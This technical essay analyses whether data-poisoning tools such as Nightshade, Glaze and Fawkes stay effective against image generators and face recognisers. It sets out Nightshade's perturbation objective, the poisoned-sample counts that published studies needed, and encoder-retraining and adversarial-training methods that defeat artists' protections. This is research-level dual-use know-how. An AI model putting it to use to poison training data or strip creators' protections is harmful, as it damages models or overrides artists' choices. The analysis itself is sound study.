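| 100 pictures captioned "dog", 60 poisoned | Ten destinations | One destination |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that look like dogs to the model | 40 | 40 |
| Pictures at each wrong destination | 6 | 60 |
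| Most common content | dog | cat |
| Wrong results, sampling from the data | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong results, guidance at $w = 1$ | about 8% | about 36% |

So the commenter has a point about generators as people use them. But the calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish a poisoned latent from an ordinary cat's. If it can, the error rate goes back towards 60% in both columns.

### Shared patterns come first

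A network might also avoid the effects of poisoned images that disagree because training ends before it learns their errors. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found evidence of this in classifiers. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training data in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with noise, either by randomising labels or by replacing pictures with static. With random labels, the network first learned the patterns that many examples shared, and its accuracy on clean validation pictures peaked before it had fitted most of its training labels. That accuracy then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

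Stopping training at the peak limits the damage but doesn't undo it, since the peak was lower on noisier datasets. Arpit and colleagues also slowed the memorising of random labels with regularisation, techniques that keep a network from fitting its data too closely. The most effective was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and reduced accuracy on real data only slightly. Both early stopping and regularisation depend on the errors having no pattern.

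Diffusion models show a similar order. The networks that Bonnaire and colleagues trained on greyscale portraits produced good samples after about 100,000 steps but began copying training images only after roughly 300 steps per image, or three million steps for 10,000 portraits. Copying still started later with more pictures when every update used the whole dataset, which meant that at any given step each picture had been used equally often, whatever the dataset's size. The delay was therefore not only due to larger datasets repeating each picture less often.

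Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. Part of it is smooth and would be nearly the same for any other sample of portraits from the same source. The rest is irregular and depends on which portraits are in the dataset. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the irregular part becomes harder to fit as the dataset grows.

To see what this implies for poison, write the latent of a poisoned dog picture as

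$$x_i + s + r_i$$

where $x_i$ is the latent of the clean picture, $s$ is the shift that all the poisoned dog pictures have in common, and $r_i$ is whatever is peculiar to the perturbation of picture $i$. Another scrape of the same web would contain different values of $r_i$ but the same $s$. The shared shift therefore belongs to the part of the function that the network learns early, along with fur and ears. Only the exact values of $r_i$ belong to the part that it learns late or never. Bonnaire and colleagues trained on faces without captions, so applying their result to the meaning of a word is an extrapolation, though the reasoning doesn't depend on what the pictures show.

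Splitting the poison among several destinations doesn't make each error unique either. If a tenth of the roughly 600,000 dog pictures in LAION-Aesthetic were poisoned and split evenly among ten destinations, each destination would still have 6,000 pictures, which is plenty for a shared pattern. The errors would be unique only if there were nearly as many destinations as poisoned pictures.

A generator also doesn't face the conflict that makes a classifier slow to learn random labels. If some pictures of dogs are labelled "dog" and others "lamp", a classifier can fit both labels only by memorising which picture has which. A generator already has to learn many kinds of image for the caption "dog", including poodles, cartoons and balloon animals, and the loss rewards it for covering them all. It can learn a group of catlike latents with that caption as one more kind.

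Disagreement may at least slow the learning of the errors. In the example with 60% of the pictures poisoned, a single destination adds a variance of $0.24L^2$ along one direction, while each of ten destinations adds only about $0.056L^2$ along its own. In Wang and Pehlevan's linear theory, learning time is inversely proportional to variance, so if clean dogs vary little in these directions, the theory implies that the model takes about 4.3 times as long to learn the disagreeing errors. Their experiments suggest a smaller delay. When they trained a fully connected network on photographs of faces, the time to learn a direction in which the variance of its output rose during training was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the data's variance. By that relationship, the disagreeing errors would take about twice as long to learn.

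The convolutional networks common in image generators may have no delay at all. Wang and Pehlevan found that these networks lack a learning order and attributed this to their width. A network with four channels (parallel grids of numbers) per layer learned slowly and in a clear order, while one with 128 learned nearly all directions at once. They suggest that the order could matter more in newer generators whose latents have many channels. Even there, a model that trains long enough to draw fine detail has also had time to learn other low-variance patterns, so a delay gives little protection.

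### When wrong captions help

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) provide the best experimental support for the commenter in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*. They trained latent diffusion models from scratch on ImageNet and on CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. For ImageNet they replaced some class labels with random ones, and for CC3M they swapped captions between random pairs of pictures. The corrupted share was 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 15 or 20%.

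Slight corruption, which Chen and colleagues define as up to 7.5%, improved the models. Their pictures were more varied and had a lower FID than those from models trained on clean data. Pictures from the models trained on CC3M also matched their prompts better, according to an automated comparison. With more corruption, almost every measure worsened again, although some stayed better than with clean data. Slight corruption also helped when GPT-4 wrote the false captions, when only certain ImageNet classes contained errors, and with other kinds of diffusion model.

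Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified mathematical model in which each class is a bell-shaped cluster of points. In this model, a little noise in the captions keeps the generator from fitting its training examples too closely, which makes its output more varied and closer to the true distribution. If that is right, the wrong captions aren't needed, and they tried adding random noise to the numbers that represent each caption instead. On ImageNet, this lowered the FID of their main model from 9.44 to 6.91.

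The errors in these datasets were about as varied as errors can be. ImageNet has roughly 1,280 pictures per class, so with 7.5% random labels, about 96 of the pictures labelled as any one class really show something else. Those 96 come from 999 other classes, and hardly any two show the same thing. The models also generated their pictures with guidance, which should suppress such errors almost entirely, because only about one teapot in 13,000 would be labelled as any particular dog breed. FID is also calculated without the prompts, so it hardly penalizes a model for generating a convincing teapot when asked for a dog. The improved match between prompts and pictures is better evidence that the wrong captions did no harm.

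vidarh's comparison of poison to the ordinary noise of the web therefore holds for errors that are both rare and scattered. It holds less well for a popular tool, even one whose destinations were random, because most of the measures that improved at 7.5% were getting worse again by 20%.

### Who chooses the destination

Whether Nightshade users' poisoned images have different destinations depends on the software, because users don't choose the destinations themselves. The released app has settings for the strength of the perturbation, the time to spend computing it, the output folder and a tag that names the picture's main subject. The app analyses the picture and suggests a tag, which the user confirms or corrects.

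That appears to be deliberate. For the strongest attack, the University of Chicago advises using Nightshade to make the same change to all images of a concept, for example by making every car look like a cow to the model. The user guide gives this as the reason the app has to know what a picture shows. It doesn't explain how the app chooses a target from a tag, but the advice makes sense only if the same tag gives every user the same target. Two strangers who both tag their pictures "car" would then be coordinating without knowing it, and the commenter's cartoonist and pointillist would both be turning cats into the same thing.

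Artists could still cause some disagreement by choosing different tags. The guide sometimes recommends a more specific word, such as "supergirl" instead of "girl", so one artist may tag a husky "dog" and another "husky". The Phoblographer, a photography site that tried the app, found that it correctly suggested "boats" for one photo but suggests tags only for single pictures, so people who process batches have to choose their own. If "boat", "boats" and "ship" lead to different destinations, the poison for these closely related concepts will partly disagree.

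Modified versions of the tool are a more serious source of disagreement. Zhao expected Nightshade to become more powerful as people made their own versions, but a version with its own list of destinations would pull the same words toward different concepts. The coordination argument is therefore stronger against many competing tools than against one tool with many users.

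## When training can learn to ignore a perturbation

vidarh's other argument, that a model learns to ignore poison, doesn't require artists to disagree. It works best when they all use the same tool, because their perturbations then have something in common. Suppose a million pictures of dogs, teapots and castles carry Nightshade's perturbations and accurate captions. A model that trains on them has ample evidence that the perturbation carries no information about what a picture shows, and could learn to disregard it. If so, the most popular tool would be the first to fail.

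The argument holds under three conditions. The caption has to be right, because the model can learn only from the caption that the altered picture still shows a dog. Training has to update the network that the perturbation fools. The perturbations the model has to resist must resemble those it trained on.

Nightshade's pictures are designed to have accurate captions, which get them past human reviewers. Those captions could also let a model that learns to ignore the perturbation associate the pictures with the correct concept. This doesn't work for dirty-label poison, such as a photo of a cat captioned "dog", because the caption is wrong and the picture has no perturbation to ignore.

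### How adversarial training works

In *adversarial training*, the method that vidarh compared to training on poison, developers attack their own model while they train it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those that change no pixel value by more than a small amount. For a classifier that is training on a picture of a dog, the procedure is:

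1. The program adds a random perturbation from $S$ to the picture.
2. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the result so that it stays within $S$. It repeats this several times.
3. It gives the network the perturbed picture with the correct label, "dog", and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.
4. For the next batch of pictures, it searches for new perturbations against the adjusted weights.

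Because of the last step, learning one fixed pattern is not enough. Once the network resists a perturbation, the search finds another that still works. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still classified 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried, and over 64% when the attack was computed without access to the network. The method needs larger networks than ordinary training, and it is designed to give resistance only to perturbations within $S$.

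When a generator trains on scraped poisoned images, the perturbations don't change as it improves. The artist's software computed each one once, before the picture went online, using an image encoder rather than the generator's own weights.

Scraped poisoned images also come without a correct training target. The generator has to reproduce each image's latent, which includes the perturbation, even if the caption is accurate.

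A fixed perturbation is much easier for a developer to resist than one that adapts to the model, as experiments on face recognition have shown.

### Face recognisers that trained on cloaked photos

In July 2020, the University of Chicago lab that later made Glaze and Nightshade released Fawkes, a tool against unauthorised face recognition. *Fawkes* (2020) describes how the tool "cloaks" a user's photos by making small pixel changes that shift them a long way in a recognition model's feature space, using images of another person as a guide. If a company scrapes the cloaked photos and trains a recogniser on them, the recogniser learns the wrong features and fails to identify the user in ordinary photos. LowKey, which another academic team released in January 2021, works similarly. Both tools compute their perturbations against a few known recognition models, and their developers hope the perturbations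 will also work on others.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested what happens when the recogniser trains on cloaked faces. They used FaceScrub, a collection of over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity stood in for the user. The cloaking tool perturbed 70% of that person's pictures, all of which were used for training, and the other 30% stayed clean for testing. The recogniser was a *feature extractor*, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers. It identified a new photo by finding the training photo with the closest numbers. The team repeated each experiment with 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

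The tools worked against an ordinary recogniser called WebFace. WebFace misidentified protected users in 55 to 77% of their clean test photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

The team then set aside half of the celebrities, 265 people, as a public dataset that any company could assemble. They ran these people's pictures through the tools as an ordinary user would, without needing to know how the tools worked. The original Fawkes altered the pictures of all 265, LowKey those of 150, and an updated Fawkes those of 50. Finally, they fine-tuned WebFace for 500 steps, with 32 pictures per step, to give the correct name for both the clean and the perturbed pictures.

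The retrained recogniser resisted all three attacks, even though the protected users in the test were not among the 265. Its error rate for them was no higher than for the average user. The same extractor resisted the tools on a second dataset. The method also worked for two other ways of building a recogniser.

So models can quickly learn to disregard a perturbation. All three conditions held here: the pictures had the right names, the team trained the network that the tools had fooled, and the test pictures came from the same tools as the training pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that this was easier than adversarial training because the attack did not change.

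They also suggest that the same thing could happen without anyone planning it. Some people have both cloaked and ordinary photos online, because they forgot to cloak a few or because a friend posted some. Training a recogniser on both kinds under the same name would favour features that survive the cloak. This is very close to vidarh's argument, although the experiment used pairs the team had made on purpose. A tool might prevent it by adding secret randomness for each user, so that resistance to one person's cloak wouldn't extend to another's, but nobody had built such a tool in 2021.

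### Published pictures stay fixed while models change

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also asked whether the company needs to train against the tools at all. Their main argument is that the company chooses its model after users have perturbed and posted their photos. Users can't change the copies that a scraper takes, but the company can choose a new model every year.

They describe this as a game in rounds. In each round the user posts new photos, perhaps with a better tool, and the company adds them to its collection. If the company finds a model in 2025 that resists the tools of 2021, it can train that model only on photos up to 2021. Those photos are enough because a person's face changes little in a few years, and later improvements to the tool can't protect photos the company already has. They therefore reject the idea of an arms race, since the user's perturbation has to defeat every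 future model, while the company needs only one model that works.

The results supported this. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only the recogniser whose weights it had used to compute the perturbations. The April 2021 update produced a 100% error rate on its new target, Celeb1M, and worked on several other established recognisers. But it failed against MagFace, released a month earlier, and against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the team had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey defeated MagFace. The fine-tuned CLIP made errors on 16% of photos protected by LowKey, twice its rate for unprotected people.

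Users who switched to the updated cloak gained little protection. Celeb1M's error rate was 100% when all of a person's photos carried the updated cloak, but only 6% when half carried the original cloak instead. The original cloak didn't work on Celeb1M, so those older photos were as useful to it as clean ones.

The team found the same decline outside face recognition. They computed perturbations against four image classifiers that were current in 2015. The perturbations reduced the share of pictures with the right label among the classifiers' top five guesses from 93% to zero. On the same perturbed pictures, the share was 36% for a network from December 2015 and 86% for one from October 2020.

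None of these later models had trained on the perturbations, so they hadn't learned to ignore them. The tools lost their effect because computer vision had advanced, and this would have happened even if nobody had used them. vidarh's prediction that such tools will fail may therefore come true for a reason unrelated to their popularity.

In some ways the company's task was easier in the experiments than it would be in practice, because the pictures were curated and already cropped to the face, and only one person at a time used protection. Resistance might have reduced accuracy, since the fine-tuned CLIP was slightly less accurate on clean photos than the best recognisers. The team avoided this by running MagFace first and using the more resistant model only when MagFace's confidence was low. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace on clean photos.

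### Why a frozen encoder prevents this in image generators

In the face experiment, the tools fooled the network that was being trained, but in latent diffusion they fool the encoder, which stays fixed while the generator trains. A poisoned dog picture with a catlike latent therefore keeps that latent throughout training, no matter how many such pictures the dataset contains.

According to *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), developers normally freeze the encoder both when they train a model from scratch and when they update an existing one, so the training data has no effect on it. All Stable Diffusion 1.x models use the same encoder, and the 2.x models kept it and changed only the decoder.

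A new version of a generator may therefore be no harder to fool than the old one. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* with PhotoGuard, a tool meant to stop people from editing a picture with AI. Like Nightshade, PhotoGuard pushes the picture's latent towards that of a different image. The researchers computed the perturbations against Stable Diffusion 1.5, then edited the pictures with both 1.5 and 2.0. The FID between edits of protected pictures and edits of clean ones, where a higher number means more disruption, was 69.9 for version 1.5 and 67.5 for version 2.0. The perturbation worked almost as well on the new version, as one would expect if both versions share an encoder.

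Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, tested whether distorted latents are harder for a generator to learn, using nine kinds of protective perturbation, including Glaze. They first confirmed that the perturbations moved a photo's latent further than random noise of the same strength did. Then they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a single photo until it reproduced that photo, and compared the latent it generated with the one it had trained on. The match was about as good for protected photos as for clean ones.

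The poison works because the generator accurately learns whatever the encoder produces, so the generator makes no mistake that more training could correct. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) supports this. Its perturbations were much less effective when they couldn't exploit the encoder and had to act on the denoising network directly.

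Peng and colleagues' measurements show that two photos that look nearly the same to a person can have quite different latents. This counts against a common objection to all such tools. *Glaze and the Effectiveness of Anti-AI Methods for Diffusion Models*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that they can't work because "AI sees what humans see". It also asserts that fine-tuning on Nightshade pictures does no harm, but gives no data.

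### Retraining the encoder

Developers could of course stop freezing the encoder. Whether that removes the poison depends on how they retrain it.

Stable Diffusion XL is a partial example. *SDXL* (2023) reports that its developers kept the architecture of the original autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) but retrained it from scratch, on batches of 256 pictures instead of 9, to get sharper fine detail. This training did not teach the autoencoder to resist perturbations, but a perturbation that exploits the old encoder's exact weights could still lose some of its effect on new ones. This seems to have happened to a modest degree. In Shan and colleagues' tests, Nightshade pictures made with Stable Diffusion 2 poisoned SDXL 78% of the time, compared with 91% for pictures made with SDXL itself.

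Training the encoder on the perturbed pictures themselves has a much larger effect. Peng and colleagues added a small number of new weights to the autoencoder and trained these for 1,000 steps to minimise

$$\lVert \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_a)) - x_a \rVert_2^2$$

where $x_a$ is a protected picture and $\mathcal{D}$ the decoder. The autoencoder only had to reproduce the picture it was given, perturbation included. This requires neither a caption nor a clean copy. A poisoned dog picture still shows a dog in its pixels, and an unchanged decoder would turn a catlike latent into something else, so the encoder can reduce its error only by moving the latent back towards a dog's. RubberElectrons's question about how anyone could train out a corruption without pristine data has an answer here, because the altered picture is itself close enough to the original.

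After this step, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a person's protected photos and measured how often it drew a recognisable face and how closely that face matched theirs. The table gives the results for celebrity portraits from the CelebA-HQ dataset.

| Face similarity (higher means the protection fails) | Mist | Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.160 | 0.363 |
| New weights in the decoder only | 0.152 | 0.398 |
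| New weights in the encoder only | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| New weights in both | 0.572 | 0.610 |

Retraining the decoder did almost nothing, while retraining the encoder undid much of the protection. This is probably the closest match to vidarh's scenario in an image generator, since the perturbations were fixed and nobody supplied clean copies. If developers regularly retrained their encoders on fresh scrapes, a popular tool would supply the examples that weaken it. But the experiment favoured retraining, because the team adapted the encoder to the same few photos they then used for fine-tuning. In a web scrape, poisoned pictures would be a small minority and would have little influence on the encoder's training.

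In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied true adversarial training to Stable Diffusion's encoder. For each of 100,000 ordinary pictures, they searched for the small perturbation that most damaged the reconstruction, then adjusted the encoder so that the perturbed picture decoded to the clean original. An extra term in the loss kept the latents of clean pictures close to their old values, so existing generators could still use them.

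They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures, varying the share poisoned with Nightshade. Even a small share of poison succeeded with the standard encoder, but with the retrained one the success rate stayed low at every share they tried. The retrained encoder also resisted clearly visible perturbations almost twice as strong as those it had trained on. Its reconstructions were better on most measures, and a generator trained from scratch with it did about as well as one trained with the standard encoder.

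This is good evidence that Nightshade can be made to fail, but not that its popularity would be the cause. Lee and colleagues' program made its own perturbations, so a developer could follow the same recipe before any artist had used the tool. Zhao and colleagues at Peking University used only random noise. They added it to about 2,000 ordinary pictures and trained an encoder to give each noisy picture the latent that the old encoder gave its clean version. This took about an hour on one graphics card. In the PhotoGuard test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new encoder reduced the FID from 69.9 to 33.7. That test involved editing rather than poisoning, but it suggests that the training perturbations don't have to resemble the real ones very closely.

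### Newer encoders

According to *LDM-is-AE* (2026), latent diffusion models still typically use a frozen encoder. The paper proposes instead training one network to encode and generate together, with supervision from the images themselves. In such a system, training would also update the part that a perturbation fools.

Training the encoder and the generator together doesn't guarantee that the encoder will learn to ignore a perturbation. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) discusses REPA-E, a 2025 method that trains both at once. REPA-E doesn't use the generator's main loss to update the encoder, because its developers found that doing so made the latents collapse. An encoder can make the generator's task trivially easy by giving every picture nearly the same latent. REPA-E's encoder learns instead from reconstruction and from a second loss, which falls as the generator's internal features get closer to those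 of DINO, a separate image-recognition model. If a Nightshade perturbation doesn't mislead DINO, that loss might move the latent of a poisoned dog picture back towards that of an ordinary dog picture.

*UniRA* (2026) instead builds its encoder by training an image-recognition model to reconstruct pictures. Its latents reflect what a picture shows more directly than those of older encoders do. That could make it harder for a small perturbation to make a dog's latents resemble a cat's, or it could give an attacker a clearer target. Nobody appears to have tested whether Nightshade pictures poison generators with these kinds of encoders. The nearest evidence again comes from editing, where Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one recent transformer-based model may carry over poorly to another. Existing poison may well be weaker on newer generators, but a new version of Nightshade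 could target their encoders.

### What carries over from faces to generators

Artists face the same order of events as users of Fawkes. Once a scraper has copied a Nightshade picture, its perturbation is fixed, and a developer can choose an encoder years later. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about tools against style mimicry, which they say offer only "a false sense of security". The paper shares two authors with the face study.

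Old poison can also make new poison less effective, as the old Fawkes photos did. If an encoder resists the original perturbation, an old Nightshade picture of a dog functions as a normal dog picture with an accurate caption. Suppose 10% of all dog pictures carry the old perturbation and another 10% carry a new one that works. The poisoned share is then 10%, not 20%, and the old pictures add to the clean data that the new ones have to overcome. A popular tool could hinder its successors in this way, much as vidarh predicted, but the cause would be dilution rather than anything the model had learned about perturbations.

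Changing the network is harder for a generator's developer than for a face-recognition company. The company can run its stored photos through a better extractor and compare the new features immediately. A generator's weights depend on the latents it trained on, so a new encoder usually means retraining the generator. Lee and colleagues avoid most of this retraining with an encoder that keeps clean latents where they were. Their encoder protects only later training, though, and doesn't repair a generator that has already learned to draw cats for "dog".

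A developer also can't always use older data instead. Scrapes from before Nightshade's release contain plenty of pictures of dogs, but none of a character or style that first appeared afterwards.

Delay helps artists more than it helps people hiding from face recognition, because one successful recogniser can expose a person for as long as their face stays recognisable. Nightshade's stated purpose is to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, and it does that if a developer has to retrain a single model, even if the next encoder defeats it. But an artist who wants to keep their work out of every future model needs lasting protection, as Fawkes users do.

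The two kinds of tool also differ in how much clean data they can tolerate. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unprotected photo online greatly weakened a user's cloak, so face cloaking works only if nearly all of a person's pictures are cloaked. Nightshade is designed to work when clean pictures of a concept far outnumber the poisoned ones.

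## When poisoned images agree: the wrong concept is learned

Shan and colleagues argue that an attacker does not need millions of poisoned pictures to affect a model trained on 600 million. To corrupt the word "dog", the attacker has to counter only the pictures that teach the model about dogs. Even a word this common appears in only about one caption in a thousand, a shortage that the team calls *concept sparsity*.

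Sparsity reduces the number of poisoned images an attack needs, but it doesn't explain how a minority of images could outweigh the rest. Under the mixture formula, if 1% of a word's training images are poisoned, only 1% of the results would be wrong, which hardly anyone would notice. But the Nightshade paper argues that a small minority can almost completely change what a model generates for a word, because poisoned images agree with one another far more than clean ones do.

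Clean pictures captioned "dog" might include a poodle on a sofa, a sled team in a blizzard and a child with a dog on her T-shirt, so much of what a network learns from them is about sofas, snow and T-shirts. If every poisoned picture pairs a plain caption about a dog with the latent of a plain cat, nearly everything the network learns from them is to link the word "dog" with cats, and each poisoned picture strengthens the same link.

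### How Nightshade makes the pictures agree

The attacker starts with dog pictures whose captions are mainly about the dog. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, calls the generated cats that serve as targets anchor images. A generated cat tends to be a typical cat, with fewer oddities than a photo from the web, so the anchors resemble one another. For a dog picture $x$ and an anchor $x_a$, the program searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

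$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_a) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{LPIPS}(\delta) \le p$$

Glaze also uses LPIPS to measure visibility, and Shan gives examples with a budget $p$ of 0.07. Repeating the search over many dog pictures produces a cluster of similar latents from images that all have "dog" in their captions.

A poisoned image with an accurate caption works only if the perturbation changes what the generator receives, so the perturbation has to suit the network that processes the picture. Pan and colleagues tried a clean-label attack designed to raise a classifier's error. It had little effect on a diffusion model, which drew the requested object every time.

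### How many pictures it took

Shan and colleagues tested four generators. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned web pictures and updated three existing models: Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. They attacked 121 concepts, including 91 objects and 30 art styles. To score an attack, they prompted the poisoned model for the concept and used CLIP to classify the resulting picture from a list of concepts. The attack succeeded if CLIP's classification was anything except the requested concept. They also recruited people to rate how well the pictures matched their prompts.

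The model trained from scratch had, on average, about 2,260 clean pictures of each concept or something closely related. The first attack, dirty-label poison, paired captions for one concept with ordinary pictures of another. It succeeded 77% of the time with 500 such pairs and 92% of the time with 1,000. Nightshade needed only about 100 pictures for a comparable effect.

The number of poisoned images needed for the attack to succeed 90% of the time rose linearly with the number of related clean images, and was only about 2% of that number.

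There is also some evidence that the models learned the new link and were not merely damaged. A generator's cross-attention shows which parts of a picture it associates with each prompt word. In Shan's examples, the poisoned model associated "hat" with a banana and "handbag" with a fork, the destination concepts of those two attacks.

vidarh had predicted that training would eventually correct for poison, and Shan and colleagues tested one version of that prediction. They continued to train a poisoned model on 200,000 clean pictures, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

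Concept sparsity applies to clean pictures too, which limits how much the 200,000 extra ones could correct. The average concept in these experiments had 986,000 related pictures among the roughly 600 million in LAION-Aesthetic. If the extra clean pictures had the same mix, only about 330 of them were related to the poisoned concept. The result therefore shows that the wrong link survives a few hundred correct examples. The mixture formula implies that it would not survive another full training run on hundreds of thousands of clean pictures of dogs.

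### Related words and other generators

Poison aimed at one word also affects related words, an effect Shan and colleagues call *bleed-through*. After training on 200 poisoned pictures of dogs, SDXL failed on closely related prompts that had not been attacked. Poisoning "fantasy art" damaged prompts such as "a dragon" but had little effect on unrelated ones. The damage decreased with distance from the attacked word in the text encoder's output. With 100 poisoned pictures, the attacked word failed about 85% of the time and its nearest neighbours about three quarters of the time. Words at a medium distance failed about a fifth of the time, and distant words about 5% of the time, which is no more often than a clean model might fail.

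An ideal learner that treated each caption separately would show none of this, but a real network uses the same weights for related words. Shared weights can't explain why the attack is so strong, though. If they only spread a fixed amount of damage over more words, the attacked word would be damaged less than the mixture formula predicts, but it is damaged far more.

Wu, Yu and colleagues separately found the same effect in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. They poisoned models to make harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produce unsafe images. This worked, but it also changed the results of prompts they had not targeted, which would make the attack easier to notice.

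Artists cannot know which generator will train on their work, so Nightshade also has to work on models other than the one used to compute the perturbation. In Shan and colleagues' tests, it was somewhat less effective on other models, but its success rate stayed above 70% for every pairing of the four models. It is hard to explain why DeepFloyd was about as vulnerable as the others, since it works directly on pixels and has no encoder of the kind that Nightshade is supposed to fool. Either the perturbations contain traces of the destination concept that a pixel model can learn, or something else about the poisoned images contributes to the effect.

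### Newer models

In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, tested a different attack. They perturbed pictures to fool the programs that many developers now use to write captions. Such a program might, for example, caption a picture of a statue as a cat. The generator then trains on a picture of a statue with the wrong caption, as with dirty-label poison, so the attack doesn't depend on the generator's encoder.

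For each of 25 concepts, they put 125 of these pictures into an update of 12,500 pairs. They also ran the experiment with ordinary pictures whose captions they had changed by hand. The table gives the proportion of results in which CLIP did not recognise the requested concept.

| Generator | Perturbed pictures with wrong captions | Ordinary pictures with wrong captions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
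| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

FLUX was the most vulnerable of the three models, although it was released in 2024, has 12 billion parameters, and uses a transformer instead of the U-Net used by the Stable Diffusion models. Greater size and a newer architecture evidently don't stop a generator from learning an error that its training images share.

These results don't show whether Nightshade's own perturbations still work on FLUX, because neither kind of poison had to fool FLUX's encoder. Wu and colleagues expect clean-label poison made for one model to have little impact on others. The transfer results in the Nightshade paper support a less pessimistic view, even though the two papers share several authors. *Customization under Fire* (2026) uses Nightshade as one of seven baselines for attacks on LoRAs, small add-ons that change what an existing generator draws. But people train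 LoRAs on such small sets of pictures that a few dozen poisoned ones are easily a majority.

The small number of poisoned pictures in these experiments is less surprising when compared with the number of clean pictures of the same concept. In an update of 100,000 new pictures, 100 poisoned dogs can match all the clean dogs. Shan and colleagues' dirty-label attack on SDXL used updates of that size, and its effect was apparent with 1,000 poisoned pictures but not with 500. In the later experiment, 125 poisoned pictures were enough for 93% success on the same model, but the update was an eighth of the size. In both cases, the poison for one concept made up about 1% of the update. This is what one would expect if the poison's share of the update matters and the count doesn't, though the match may be partly luck because the experiments differed in other ways, including the number of concepts under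 attack.

### More damage than the poisoned share predicts

According to the mixture formula derived earlier, the rate of wrong results should equal the poisoned share of the concept's pictures. For the model trained from scratch, 500 dirty-label pictures among 2,260 clean ones made up 18% of the total, but the observed failure rate was 77%. With 1,000 dirty-label pictures, the poisoned share was 31% and the failure rate was 92%. Nightshade pictures equal to 2% of the clean ones also made up about 2% of the total, but the failure rate was 90%.

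An experiment by Pan and colleagues, from outside Chicago, came much closer to the formula. They ran their attack with stamped, miscaptioned pictures on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, and on Caltech15, their own set of 15. They then asked the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for the target category and used a classifier to check what it drew.

| Experiment | Poisoned share of the concept | Wrong results |
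|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, 500 mislabelled pictures | 18% | 77% |
| Shan and colleagues, 1,000 mislabelled pictures | 31% | 92% |
| Shan and colleagues, Nightshade pictures | about 2% | 90% |
| Pan and colleagues, ImageNette | 31% | 34% |
| Pan and colleagues, ImageNette | 47% | 54% |
| Pan and colleagues, Caltech15 | 41% | 53% |
| Pan and colleagues, Caltech15 | 58% | 70% |

At a poisoned share of 31%, one team's model failed 92% of the time and the other's 34%. The gap widens at low shares. When Pan and colleagues altered only 1% of the pictures outside the target category (about 8% of the target's captions on ImageNette), the stamp still appeared in the results, but mostly on pictures of the right object. Nightshade caused near-total failure with a quarter of that 8%.

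The newer Chicago experiments are harder to interpret. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, 25 poisoned pictures per concept produced failures in 58% of results, 50 in 82%, 75 in 87%, 100 in 89% and 125 in 95%. The clean model already failed 9% of the time. The update also contained 9,375 clean pictures spread over many subjects, so a reasonable guess is that about 20 showed each concept. On that assumption, the mixture formula, with the 9% added for ordinary failures, predicts 60%, 74%, 81%, 85% and 87%, all within eight points of the observed rates. A shortage of clean pictures may therefore be enough to explain the high failure rates.

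The same team also trained a smaller model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned pictures per concept. It failed 97% of the time. For a concept as common as "dog", such a dataset would contain roughly 500 clean pictures, so the formula predicts a failure rate of about 50%. The 97% rate exceeds that prediction, though by less than in the Nightshade paper.

### Possible reasons for the excess

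Scoring is the simplest possible explanation for the excess, but it works only if the poison also spoils pictures that would otherwise have shown the right concept. Any picture that CLIP doesn't recognise counts as a success for the attacker, so a misshapen dog counts as much as a perfect cat. Clean models fail this test less than a tenth of the time, though, and adding that to a predicted 18% gives only about a quarter. The human ratings also broadly agreed with CLIP's. Wu and colleagues observed that the wrong pictures often matched the destination concept directly, which suggests that general damage isn't the full explanation. But a quarter of the update in their experiment was poisoned, across 25 concepts, so some general damage would not be surprising.

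The wording of the prompts is a better candidate explanation. The 2,260 clean pictures include every picture related to a concept, whatever else its caption mentions. If the test prompt just asks for a dog, the model may rely mostly on plain captions about dogs, and poison may make up a much larger share of those.

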